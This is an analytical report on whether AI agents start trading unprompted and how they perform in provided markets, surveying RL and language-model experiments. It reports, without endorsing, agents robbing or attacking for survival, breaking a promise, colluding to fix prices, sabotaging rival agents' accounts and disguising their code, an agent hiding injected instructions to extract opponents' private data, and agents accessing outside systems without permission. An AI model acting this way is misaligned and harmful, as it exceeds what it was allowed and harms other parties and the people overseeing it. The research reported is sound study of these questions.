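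Some societies have depended little on markets. The Lhomi expected to eat what they grew and to barter or sell only the surplus. They worked on one another's farms in return for similar help, hardly anyone worked for wages, and land was not freely for sale. Henrich and colleagues judged that the lives of the Hadza would change little if markets suddenly disappeared.

Exchange is very widespread. It occurs among foragers, farmers and prisoners, sometimes between enemies and sometimes against orders, so it probably arises from something nearly all humans share. Markets that people depend on for their livelihoods are much less common. A city worker who sells her labour and buys all her food needs employers, shops, a currency, and laws that let people hire labour and own land. Many societies of equally intelligent people never built such a system.

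## Whether artificial agents start trading without being told to

Humans everywhere exchange things, but they share an evolutionary history as well as intelligence, so studying human societies can't show which of the two leads people to trade. Researchers can separate the two by studying software agents. An experiment tests this better if it gives agents a reason to trade and lets them work out whether and how to do it. If the experimenter assigns some agents to be buyers and others to be sellers, the experimenter has already decided that they will trade.

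### Learning to accept money

In 1990, the economists Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent published an early experiment with learning agents. They used an economy that Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and Randall Wright had designed so that no two agents each hold what the other wants, like Ravi, Mei and Tom with their apple, bread and cheese. QuantEcon's *Money as a Medium of Exchange among Artificially Intelligent Agents*, a lecture about the study, explains that agents can trade there only if they use some good as money, accepting it to pass on later.

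Kiyotaki and Wright had assumed that agents knew how goods were distributed among their partners and always chose the best response. Marimon and colleagues instead used classifier systems, which are sets of if-then rules such as "if I hold bread and my partner holds cheese, swap". Rules grow stronger when they lead to good results. The agents began with random rules, yet in most of the economies they settled into a Nash equilibrium. In economies with more than one equilibrium, they reached only the one in which goods that were cheap to store served as money.

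Agents can therefore learn to use money by trial and error, without anyone explaining it to them. But swapping was built into the model. It paired the agents up, and they only had to learn which swaps to accept and when to consume.

### Apples for bananas

In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Johanson, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI company, gave their agents much more to learn. The agents were neural networks that learned by reinforcement, becoming more likely to repeat whatever had earned them points. They started with no built-in knowledge of what their actions did, or that the other moving squares were agents with their own aims.

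The agents played in Fruit Market, a grid of apple and banana trees. Each game lasted 1,000 steps and had five apple farmers and five banana farmers. An apple farmer on a ripe apple tree always picked two apples at the next step, but on a banana tree it had only a 5 percent chance per step of picking two bananas. But it earned 8 points for eating a banana and only 1 for eating an apple. Banana farmers had the opposite skills and rewards. Agents lost points for walking and for going more than 30 steps without eating.

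Agents could choose among 18 offers, each giving one to three of one fruit for one to three of the other. An offer stayed visible to any agent within four tiles, and when two agents within that distance had compatible offers, the software swapped their fruit. Both sides gained from every possible trade. Even in its worst possible trade, an apple farmer gave up three apples, worth 3 points to it, for a banana worth 8.

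The agents soon learned to produce the fruit they were good at producing and trade it for the other kind to eat. When the two kinds of tree were equally common, the agents tried several rates and settled on three apples for three bananas. When apple trees were twice as common, they settled on three apples for two bananas, so apples became cheaper, as economic theory predicts. On other maps, each fruit grew in its own area. Prices differed from place to place, and Johanson and colleagues found that some agents learned to carry fruit from where it was cheap to where it was expensive.

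These agents had never bought anything or read about anyone buying anything, so they avoid the main problem with the students in the virtual village. But the software handled much of the trading for them, as the auction did for Gode and Sunder's random bidders. Eighteen of the 28 possible actions were offers, so an untrained agent choosing at random would make an offer almost two-thirds of the time. An agent also couldn't take another's fruit without giving up its own in return. The fixed roles helped as well. Johanson and colleagues report that agents with the same skills and tastes learn to gather both fruits for themselves much more easily than they learn to specialise and trade, even if trading would leave them better off.

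Johanson and colleagues also tried simpler actions, such as dropping fruit for another agent to pick up, but their agents did not learn to use these to trade rationally. According to *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the agents learned not to give fruit away. This makes sense because reinforcement can only strengthen something an agent has already done, and an agent that drops an apple before its neighbour has learned to leave a banana loses the apple.

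The agents in the 2023 paper learned to swap by dropping items and picking them up. Their world included a campfire, where they gathered and had time to try things they would otherwise rarely have tried. So the first few swaps may be the hardest to get, and a regular meeting place can help them happen.

Fruit Market is modest evidence against the natural-law view. The agents stood to gain a lot from trading and could use offers when they had them, but they didn't find a substitute when the offers were gone. A defender of the view can reply that these agents were not very capable, since they had to discover a swap by chance, whereas a person can imagine one before anyone has made it.

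### Agents that work to keep running

Language models can imagine a swap, and some recent experiments put them in worlds where they have to support themselves. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, built small worlds of six initially identical agents, all running on either a GPT or a DeepSeek model. Each agent started with 38 units of energy. Its balance then changed each day as follows:

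new energy = old energy − 3 − 0.08 × (calls to the model) + pay for solved tasks + transfers received − transfers sent

An agent whose energy reached zero stopped for good. A world could run for up to 25 days, and an agent without work or help could last about twelve. Every day there were three cybersecurity puzzles, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and software checked the answers. The agents could send messages, vote, run for office and transfer energy. Nobody told them to cooperate, repay debts or keep promises.

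Zhang and Shang ran twelve main worlds. In six of them, the agent that won an election decided who got the puzzles. In the other six, the agents held the same elections, but the winner had no power and the software assigned the puzzles at random.

The agents made 86 transfers in the twelve worlds, though two worlds had none. The transfers averaged only about 1.6 units, or roughly half a day's charge. Energy was scarce because the agents were not very good at the puzzles. They solved 62 in all, about five per world, which earned them 944 units on top of the 2,736 they started with.

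Before running the main worlds, Zhang and Shang ran a single world without any puzzles. The agents exchanged 83 messages and chose leaders who drew on a public supply of resources, but they made no transfers. Zhang and Shang conclude that without productive work, balances, messages, government and a way to transfer energy were not enough to produce transfers in that world.

This is weak evidence about the effect of work, because there was only one world without work, and two of the twelve worlds with work also had no transfers. The agents in the world without work died because they used up a separate allowance of calls to the model, while they still had energy. Zhang and Shang mention this to show that the agents had something to give, but it also means that a gift of energy would not have saved anyone. Like Anna and Ben, who had the same tastes and the same food, these agents may have had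 nothing to gain from exchange.

### Aid, loans and votes

Many of the 86 transfers were probably not exchanges. Zhang and Shang count a transfer as support if the recipient could not otherwise have covered its next daily charge, could do so afterwards, and stayed alive. They count a loan only if the agents' messages mention a debt and energy flows back within a day. They also count votes given in return for a puzzle, if the candidate won and assigned the puzzle as promised.

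| What the agents did | Winner assigns work (6 worlds) | Winner has no power (6 worlds) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers of energy | 52 | 34 | 86 |
| Support for a failing agent | 16 | 13 | 29 |
| Repaid loans | 13 | 5 | 18 |
| Votes exchanged for work | 3 | 0 | 3 |

If no transfer was counted twice, 39 were neither support nor loans, though some were probably repayments. Support looks more like a gift than an exchange, but as with the butcher and the baker, that depends on whether the agents would have stopped giving it if they got nothing back. The loans and vote deals are clearer cases of exchange. Together there were 21, about one for every 38 days that an agent was running.

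Agents traded votes only where the election winner controlled the work and could withhold it. The voter had to deliver before the candidate did, so it faced the same problem as a merchant who has to ship first. In one world, an agent offered another a puzzle in return for its support, won the election, and gave all three puzzles to others. It later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke it".

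Zhang and Shang then changed one feature at a time in groups of four worlds and compared each group with four matching worlds in which the winner assigned the work. The first row of this table follows from the differences they report.

| Version (4 worlds each) | Transfers | Support | Loans | Promises of work | Votes for work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 41 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 2 |
| No instruction to survive | 46 | 14 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
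| Neutral words for political terms | 47 | 16 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Energy has no effect on survival | 1 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 5 |

Transfers almost disappeared when agents no longer needed energy. The natural-law view would predict this, since agents gain nothing by acquiring something useless. Nearly all of the drop was in the GPT worlds, because the DeepSeek agents had made hardly any transfers before.

Even when the pay for work was useless, agents still promised work to one another and exchanged votes for it. They may have wanted the puzzles for their own sake, perhaps because companies train these models to complete tasks. Zhang and Shang interpret the larger number of promises as a shift towards competition for work. But part of the increase must have come from there being more than twice as many agent-days, since no agent died in these worlds. Per agent-day, vote deals were about as common as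 before.

Zhang and Shang also conclude that changing the wording matters much less than changing the rules. That is true of transfers as a whole and of support. But loans fell from twelve to one under each change of wording, even though energy was just as necessary as before. All twelve original loans were in two GPT worlds, so the drop may be chance. The wording might still have affected exchange more than aid, but four worlds are too few to tell.

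### When agents can also rob

Zhang and Shang's agents could not seize each other's energy. In an earlier simulation, *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), agents could rob each other, and they robbed much more than they traded. The simulation tested whether language models would behave as Thomas Hobbes predicted. Hobbes, a seventeenth-century philosopher, thought that people without a ruler live in a state of war and submit to a ruler for safety.

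Nine agents, all running on GPT-3.5, each started with two units of food and ten of land. Every day an agent ate one unit of food and chose to farm, trade, rob or donate. A robbed agent could resist, in which case the stronger agent was more likely to win, or it could give in and become the robber's subordinate, entitled to expect protection. The agents usually all ended up under a single ruler.

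Over 85 runs, robbery attempts made up 39 percent of all actions before there was a single ruler, and completed trades made up just over 4 percent. Under a ruler, robbery attempts fell to just under 4 percent and completed trades rose to nearly 7 percent. Trade grew because agents made more offers, even though the share they accepted fell slightly from about a third.

Trade increased after there was a common power, which looks like support for the institutional view, but the prompts had told the agents to be self-interested and to want status, and had given them varying degrees of aggressiveness and greed. Hunger can't explain so much robbery, because an agent with ten units of land harvested five units of food on an average day of farming, five times what it ate. When Dai and colleagues limited the model to its most likely responses, the agents only robbed and resisted. The agents also had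 little reason to trade, because they all began with the same goods and could farm equally well. None of them ever donated anything, unlike Zhang and Shang's agents, whose prompts did not tell them to be selfish.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, used more neutral instructions and newer models. Their agents could gather energy, share it, or kill another agent and take its energy, but they had no action for trading. In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other energy in sight, and each move used 2 units.

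| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked after the word "game" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83.3% | 0% |

The last column shows the results when Masumori and Ikegami added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. The percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests about six trials each, so only the large differences mean much. The paper links aggression to larger models, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in this test. The developer and a small change in the prompt each seem to have mattered at least as much as capability. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) also found wide variation between models under a neutral prompt. Some rarely broke its ethical rules,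 while others did so up to 36 times per simulation even when resources were plentiful.

Masumori and Ikegami's test shows that some models will take what they need when the rules permit it, and that others will give it away or do neither. It can't show that models prefer robbery to a worthwhile trade, because the two agents had nothing to gain from exchange. Each held the same good, and there was not enough for both. Outside such simulations, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their agents had gained access to other organisations' systems without permission.

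### Ready-made actions and human text

Both the Fruit Market agents and the language models had help. One kind of help was a ready-made action. Zhang and Shang did not tell their agents to transfer energy, but they listed transferring among the things an agent could do, which is a strong hint. The hint was not enough by itself, because the agents in two of the main worlds never transferred energy. But the experiment can't show whether any of the agents would have thought of doing so without it. The students in the virtual village had less help, because their instructions never mentioned other people's houses.

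The other kind of help came from the human writing that language models learn from. An agent that asks for a vote in return for a job may be repeating a familiar story rather than working out that both sides would gain. Masumori and Ikegami explain their results this way, arguing that human writing is full of reasoning about survival and that models learn it. If so, both the robberies and the loans could be habits copied from people. Zhang and Shang replaced the political terms, which removed some of the cues but didn't change what the model had learned.

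This matters a great deal for the natural-law view, which covers agents of any origin, but less for predicting what present AI systems will do, because companies train them on human text and they will pick up human habits from it.

Testing whether agents start trading without help would require agents that had learned nothing from people. They could carry, put down, guard and grab objects, but they would have no trade or offer action, and no software would complete a swap for them. Their skills would differ so that they could gain from trading. If two agents began leaving things for each other, the researchers could distinguish exchange from gifts by making one stop and seeing whether the other stopped too. They would also need to compare agents of different ability, measured on unrelated tasks. On the natural-law view, more capable agents would swap more, even though they could also grab.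 If they swapped more only where something protected the objects they put down, the institutional view would be the better explanation.

The campfire experiment comes closest to testing whether agents start trading on their own, since its agents had no human text and no ready-made offers. But agents trained from scratch in small worlds are far less generally capable than language models, so their failures provide little evidence about capable minds. Researchers could try to train a language model on text that never mentions trade, but they would have to remove a large part of human writing, since even ordinary words such as "owe" and "worth" imply the idea. Putting today's models in a copy of the virtual village, and again telling them nothing about other people's houses, would be much easier. That would show whether they can discover exchange without a ready-made action, but not whether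 they could have done so without learning from humans.

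## How AI agents trade when a market is provided

Zhang and Shang's agents could send one another energy, but they had no prices or marketplace. Other experimenters have given AI agents goods, money and a marketplace, and told them to trade. The results show how much of the possible gain the agents collect when someone else has built the institutions, and which agents get it.

### Four copies of an office market

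Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when copies of the AI model Claude bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office. Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents traded on the office messaging system, where software called on them in random order and each could advertise something, make an offer or close a deal. They haggled in ordinary language, with no set procedure, and could not consult the people they represented. Afterwards the employees met and handed over the goods.

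The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. People rated the fairness of individual deals close to 4 on a scale where 1 and 7 meant unfair to one side or the other, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people and goods. In two of them, including the one that counted, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants rated the results of all four before learning which one counted. The table shows how much difference Opus made. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the choice of model had no effect.

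| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per user | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The median price was $12, so two or three dollars is a large share of a typical deal. In the most striking case, the same person sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 when represented by Opus and $38 when represented by Haiku. Anthropic reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That gap probably exaggerates the Haiku buyers' disadvantage, because the two averages cover different goods. Even the same-item estimates could be too high if Opus agents were better at picking which deals to pursue.

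Better prices for one side do not add to the gains from trade, since every extra dollar the seller gets is a dollar the buyer loses. If both sides use Opus, the two price effects almost cancel out, so everyone could pay for a better agent and still get about the same prices as before.

The two extra deals per Opus user may be deals that Haiku users would otherwise have made, even though they look more like a real increase in trade. Each deal involves two users, so if the extra deals were all new, switching half of the 69 users from Haiku to Opus should have added about 36 deals. The totals don't fit this. The four markets produced 782 deals altogether, including 186 in the real market, which was all-Opus. If the two mixed markets had each produced 36 fewer than that, the other all-Opus market would have had to produce almost 300. It's more likely that Opus agents mostly got to the good deals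 first.

People with the weaker model did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of deals at 4.05 when Opus made them and 4.06 when Haiku did. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked what they had bought and sold in each, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. That split could easily be chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest preference for Opus. Anthropic reasonably worries that people with poor agents might lose out without realising it, but the survey doesn't establish that this happens.

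Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had set asking prices about $26 higher.

The agents' main weakness was that they knew little about the people they worked for. One agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another employee told her agent it could buy itself a gift for under $5, and it chose nineteen ping-pong balls for $3. It's hard to read much into that purchase, because she had prompted the agent to choose something for itself.

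The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, using money from Anthropic, and the company had promised to carry out whatever deals the agents made. A market among strangers would have more people trying to cheat and nobody to guarantee delivery.

### Books for readers

Anthropic's second market tested how well agents understood their users. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to bargain for a book they would enjoy. There were 201 participants, according to Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*.

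Each participant also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared these rankings with the agents'. For 61 percent of pairs of books, the agent and its user ranked the same book higher. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but guessing would get 50 percent.

Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents didn't know enough about their users. For example, suppose two agents each believe that their user would prefer the other's book, and each has an independent 61 percent chance of being right. If they swap, both users gain only 37 percent of the time. In 48 percent of cases one gains and the other loses, and in the remaining 15 percent both end up with a book they like less. The agents would still be right to trade on what they know, and better bargaining would not prevent these losses.

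This supports Knowledge Problem's expectation that agents would find it harder to state and learn preferences than to carry out transactions. It also complicates the natural-law view for AI agents that act for people, because such an agent can be very good at finding swaps that serve the goals it has, even when those goals poorly match its principal's.

Anthropic then reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. According to Clubic, half the agents had orders to be ruthless, while the other half also had to try to make sure everyone left with a book. The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as the ruthless ones, yet the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 points more. Agents running on Opus scored 0.12 points more than those on Haiku.

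Those scores are based on Claude's ranking of the books, not the readers' own. If an Opus agent wrongly ranks a book first and wins it, the agent scores high even though its user may not want the book. So the 0.12 is evidence that Opus is better at getting the books it ranks highly, but weaker evidence that Opus users got better books.

### Hiring another agent or doing the work oneself

To measure gains from trade, an experimenter has to know what the agents would have had without it. Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) made this comparison in *Diagon* for work such as writing code and looking up data. They gave each of 25 agents, running on five different models, one of five private sets of skills. Each round, every agent received tasks from its principal. In one version of the experiment it did the tasks itself, and in the other it had to hire another agent.

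Agents bid for a job by submitting a secret price and a plan for doing it. The agent that posted the job chose the winner. It had to pay the winner at least half of the agreed price, and decided whether to pay the rest after inspecting the finished work, without seeing the official score. The market recorded who had paid what. Every six rounds it removed the poorest agent and copied the richest, and it stopped after 24 rounds. Liu and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times.

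Surplus here means the value of the work, adjusted for quality, minus the cost of all computing, including the computing agents used for bidding and choosing. Surplus per completed task was 1.58 times as high with trade as without it, and surplus per dollar of computing was 1.55 times as high. Wealth was also more equal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one agent has everything, was 0.33 with trade and 0.42 without.

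This is some of the most direct evidence that AI agents can gain from exchange. They probably gain because an agent that specialises in documents can pass its coding tasks to one that specialises in code. But the figure is per completed task, so it leaves out tasks that nobody completed. A task that drew no bids went into a pool where its reward rose until an agent accepted it. If agents put off the tasks they were likely to do badly, the average would improve even if no agent gained from specialising. The agents also had to trade, because the market version did not let them do their own tasks.

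Transaction costs mattered even though software agents can negotiate quickly. An agent spends computing time deciding what to bid, whom to hire, whether the work is good and how much to pay, and these decisions take as much computing for a small contract as for a large one. Liu and colleagues found that contracts for a single task were worth too little to cover this expense, so they bundled ten similar tasks into each one.

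The half of the price that depended on the poster's goodwill did not always match the quality of the work. Posters could recognise excellent work and obvious failures, but for work that scored above zero and below half marks, payment had little to do with quality (a correlation of 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match). Posters also underpaid for 14 percent of the work that scored at least half marks. Agents that had paid well as posters tended to finish richer. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that bad payers were hurt by their reputations, but rich agents may have found it easier to pay in full.

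Agents also formed pairs that hired each other far more often than expected by chance. When Liu and colleagues showed agents each partner's model family, trade between families fell sharply, and neither quality nor wealth improved. An agent that prefers its own model family will miss the partners whose skills differ most from its own, where comparative advantage is likely to be greatest.

### Knowing what the other side will pay

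In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models and found that making everyone's values public often made outcomes worse. This is surprising because Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that buyers and sellers miss worthwhile deals when their values are secret. Erdogan and colleagues point out that businesses already face the question of how much to reveal. Walmart negotiates with some suppliers automatically, and Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace simulates customers' agents dealing with businesses' agents.

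Their clearest result comes from a double auction with three buyers and three sellers, all copies of one model told to maximise their own gains. Each buyer submits one bid and each seller one asking price, simultaneously and with no chance to revise. The software matches the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, the pair trades at the midpoint between the two. Trading stops at the first pair whose bid is below the asking price.

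In one version, agents knew their own value or cost and how the buyers and sellers ranked, but not anyone else's value or cost. In another, they knew everyone's values and costs. The table shows the share of the possible gains that each model realised across 30 markets.

| Model | Rankings only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
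| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Suppose an object is worth 90 to a buyer and costs a seller 30. If neither knows the other's number, the buyer might bid 75 and the seller might ask for 45, and they trade at 60. If each knows the other's number, the seller may ask for 80 because the buyer would still gain, and the buyer may bid 40 because the seller would still profit. They then fail to trade and lose a joint gain of 60.

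Something similar happened in the auctions. When agents had exact values, every model's sellers asked for prices further above their costs, and every model's buyers except Gemini 3.7 Flash's bid further below their values. The bids and asks still ranked the agents in the right order. For Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the pairs the auction formed would have captured more than 99 percent of the possible gains if they had all traded. The damage was greatest in markets where even the least profitable worthwhile trade had a wide margin. Nine of the ten models completed fewer trades there, while several completed more in markets with narrow margins.

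Publishing the values removes the obstacle in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, but the buyer and seller can still fail to agree on a price. When both know that any price from 30 to 90 would work, each has to guess which price the other will accept, and copies of one model may all conclude that they should demand a price strongly in their own favor.

The ban on revising prices probably caused much of the harm. Gode and Sunder's random programs could keep bidding until they found a match. Erdogan and colleagues' own bargaining experiment also supports this explanation. A buyer and a seller took turns naming prices for a single object, and a score measured how evenly they split the gain, from 0 if one side took everything to 1 for equal halves. With both values known and only two messages allowed, agreements by Opus 5.5, which had wrecked a sealed auction, scored 0.24, a split of about 94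 to 6. With six messages, its agreements scored 0.92, a fairly even split of about 64 to 36.

When agents can exchange only two messages, one makes an offer and the other replies. This is nearly identical to the ultimatum game that Henrich and colleagues ran in fifteen societies. When GPT-5.1 sellers knew the buyer's value and made the offer, they kept 97.3 percent of the gain in completed deals. When they received the offer, they accepted an average of 0.4 percent of the gain. In the least generous of the fifteen societies, the average offer was 25 percent. GPT-5.1 was therefore much closer to the purely selfish player of economic theory than people in any of those societies, although it had been told to pursue its own gain and they had not.

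Knowing the other side's exact values sometimes helped agents trade. Erdogan and colleagues also had pairs of agents exchange two kinds of goods in conversation. Some models were already close to the maximum when they knew only which good the other side preferred, and learning the exact values hurt them. GPT-6 Sol fell from 97.7 to 90.8 percent of the possible gains. The exact values helped other models that had been finding poor trades, raising GPT-6 Luna from 68.9 to 79.0 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 from 72.1 to 85.6. Part of this contrast is inevitable, since a model at 97.7 percent has almost no room to improve.

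The conversations suggest that GPT-6 Sol did worse because agents made more counteroffers that raised their own gain but reduced the pair's total. For example, if one offer would gain each side 6, the replying agent might propose a different swap that gains it 8 and the other agent 2, which lowers the total from 12 to 10. In markets that gave the second agent more scope for such counteroffers, their average number rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation when GPT-6 Sol learned the exact values. The second agent ended up with 11.1 percent more of the possible gains and the first with 22.5 percent less.

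With ten kinds of goods instead of two, good swaps were much harder to find, and full information raised the realised gains of nine of the ten models. GPT-5.1, for example, went from 63.8 to 80.4 percent. So agents need more detail when they have to find a deal, but may do worse with it when the deal is obvious and only the terms are unsettled.

Erdogan and colleagues chose their markets to bring out these effects, so the effect sizes may not carry over to ordinary trade. They also note that their error margins reflect differences between markets, not variation in a model's answers to the same prompt. The auction result seems to hold beyond groups of identical agents. When they mixed pairs of models, all six combinations did worse with exact values, by 4.9 to 14.6 points.

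### Sellers that fix prices

Sellers can also bargain too well as a group. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a pricing game in which three to eight Claude agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and resold them, each aiming to maximise its own profit. Economists call this Bertrand competition. If customers buy from whoever is cheapest, each seller has a reason to undercut the others slightly, and the price should fall until it barely exceeds the wholesale price.

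When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market.

The arithmetic that keeps merchants honest also holds a cartel together. Suppose *n* sellers charge an agreed price and share a total profit of 1 per round. A seller that undercuts takes almost the whole profit once, after which the price war leaves everyone with nothing. Keeping to the agreement is at least as good if

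(1/*n*)/(1 − *d*) ≥ 1, which means *d* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*,

where *d* is the discount factor. Three sellers need a *d* of at least 0.67 and eight need 0.875, so larger cartels should be harder to maintain. Anthropic found collusion across its range of group sizes.

According to Anthropic, the agents still colluded without the channel, by matching one another's prices to the penny on a public board. But copies of one model with the same costs might well choose the same price independently, and competition would also drive them to a single price. Matching counts as collusion only if the price stays well above cost.

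A cartel's higher price moves money from buyers to sellers and also prevents some trades that would have benefited both. If sellers pay 10 wholesale and refuse to sell below 15, a customer willing to pay 13 doesn't buy. These agents recognised that they could gain by cooperating and kept to their agreement, as the natural-law view predicts, but the result was less exchange.

Anthropic thinks its agents collude easily partly because they are so alike. Similarity helps agents coordinate, but it doesn't determine what they coordinate on. In another Anthropic experiment, agents that could talk to each other played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They all settled on the same strategy and then all cheated at the same moment, which ruined their earnings.

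Claude has also bargained poorly when its customers were people. In 2025 Anthropic put it in charge of a small shop in the office lunchroom, following Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs in which language models run a simulated vending-machine business. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money and that employees talked Claude into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The models in the pricing game were newer, so the contrast may be due as much to a year of progress as to the difference between human customers and AI competitors.

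### When agents want incompatible things

Some of the worst behaviour in Anthropic's study came from a dispute that no market could easily have settled. Three copies of a model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model Anthropic tested, the copies soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. The agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as somebody else's.

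A program can't be in three languages at once, and the agents had nothing to compensate one another with, whereas Fearon's two princes, who wanted the same throne, did. Each agent cared only about its own assignment, so they could only fight, give up or agree to stop.

What the agents did depended heavily on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, most of the 120 trials per model either ended with one agent locking out the others or did not end within the four hours. With Claude Mythos 5, a much newer model, 98 percent of trials ended in a truce, which often included an apology and a request for a human to decide. But the more capable agents were not uniformly gentler. Mythos agents often locked out their rivals before negotiating, and their greater skill let them do it faster.

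In another experiment, agents had to share a computer system that could handle only a limited number of jobs, and access was free. The agents flooded it by asking for a slot up to thirty times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. A price for each slot might have prevented this if the agents had limited budgets, but they did not introduce one. Anthropic suggests that a forum where agents could agree on rules might also help.

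### Finding gains and claiming them

More capable models seem to be better at pooling information and detecting lies, both of which good trade requires. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as job candidates or properties, and divided the facts so that those known to all four favoured the worse option. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups running on other models. Nearly every model chose correctly when one agent had all the facts, so the groups failed because members did not share what they knew or did not believe one another. Newer models were also better at noticing when one of four informants was lying.

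The same abilities can help an agent take a larger share. Clubic reports that AI agents in an MIT competition held more than 180,000 negotiations over matters such as employment contracts and leases. One of the most effective agents hid instructions in its messages that induced its opponents to reveal private information. The agent gained by making its opponents worse at bargaining, which creates no value for the two sides to share.

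In Erdogan and colleagues' auctions, the more capable of the two Claude models, Opus 5.5, realised one percentage point more of the possible gains than Sonnet 5 when agents knew only the rankings, but 28 points less when they knew the exact values. This shows that a market can realise less of its possible gains with a more capable model. Two models from one company can't establish a general rule, though, and GPT-5.1 lost far less than Opus 5.5 did.

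This is awkward for the natural-law view, whose defenders usually assume that agents fail to trade because they overlook the gains, so more capable agents should trade more. Opus 5.5 could hardly have overlooked the gains, since its instructions stated them exactly, yet over a third were lost because the two sides demanded incompatible prices. Erdogan and colleagues found that a mediator fixed this kind of problem in the exchange of goods. The mediator was a separate agent that knew everyone's values and proposed the swap with the largest total gain. Both sides could still refuse, and the outcome was nearly ideal.

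A defender of the natural-law claim can answer that a single sealed bid is a bad procedure, and that capable agents free to choose would talk first or appoint a mediator. The six-message negotiations make that plausible. But the experimenters chose the procedure every time, so it is still unknown whether Opus 5.5 would have chosen negotiation over the auction.

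## Whether highly capable AI systems would trade with humans

The agents in these markets traded on behalf of people, who supplied the goods and kept the proceeds. Future AI systems may be far more capable than any person, and they may pursue their own goals or serve a few owners who no longer need anyone else's labour. Whether they would trade with everyone else depends on whether people would have anything worth buying, and whether buying it would be cheaper than taking it or making a substitute. Even if they did trade, the price might be too low for people to live on.

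### Work for people in an economy full of AI

The hopeful argument starts from comparative advantage. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) accepts that AI may one day do every job better than people, but thinks most people could still have well-paid work. He argues that however good AI becomes, the computing power to run it will be limited, so using it for one job will mean giving up another, while human brains use none of it.

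In Noah Smith's example, an AI using a given amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 of value in the same hour. The AI is five times as good a doctor, but using it for medicine would give up $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000 of medical care, so it makes sense for the human to see the patient.

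Many readers thought he was promising such jobs. When he reposted the essay two years later, he stressed that he had only called them possible, and only if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. A shortage of chips would meet that condition, but a shortage of energy would not, because people need energy too. He thinks horses were replaced because the land for their stables and the labor to care for them became more valuable in other uses. He also points out that agribusiness uses most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves households in the area short.

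Noah Smith doubts that energy is the main limit at present. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so the obstacles seem to be in chip-making itself. He expects that most governments would restrict or tax AI if it started to consume too much energy, and in the repost he favours laws to stop data centres taking the energy and land that people need.

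Comparative advantage therefore gives us good reason to think that people would have something worth buying, at least while dealing with them costs less than it saves. But *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* objects that the principle leaves open how much people would earn, how many jobs there would be and who would get the gains. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that people still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than they did before cars.

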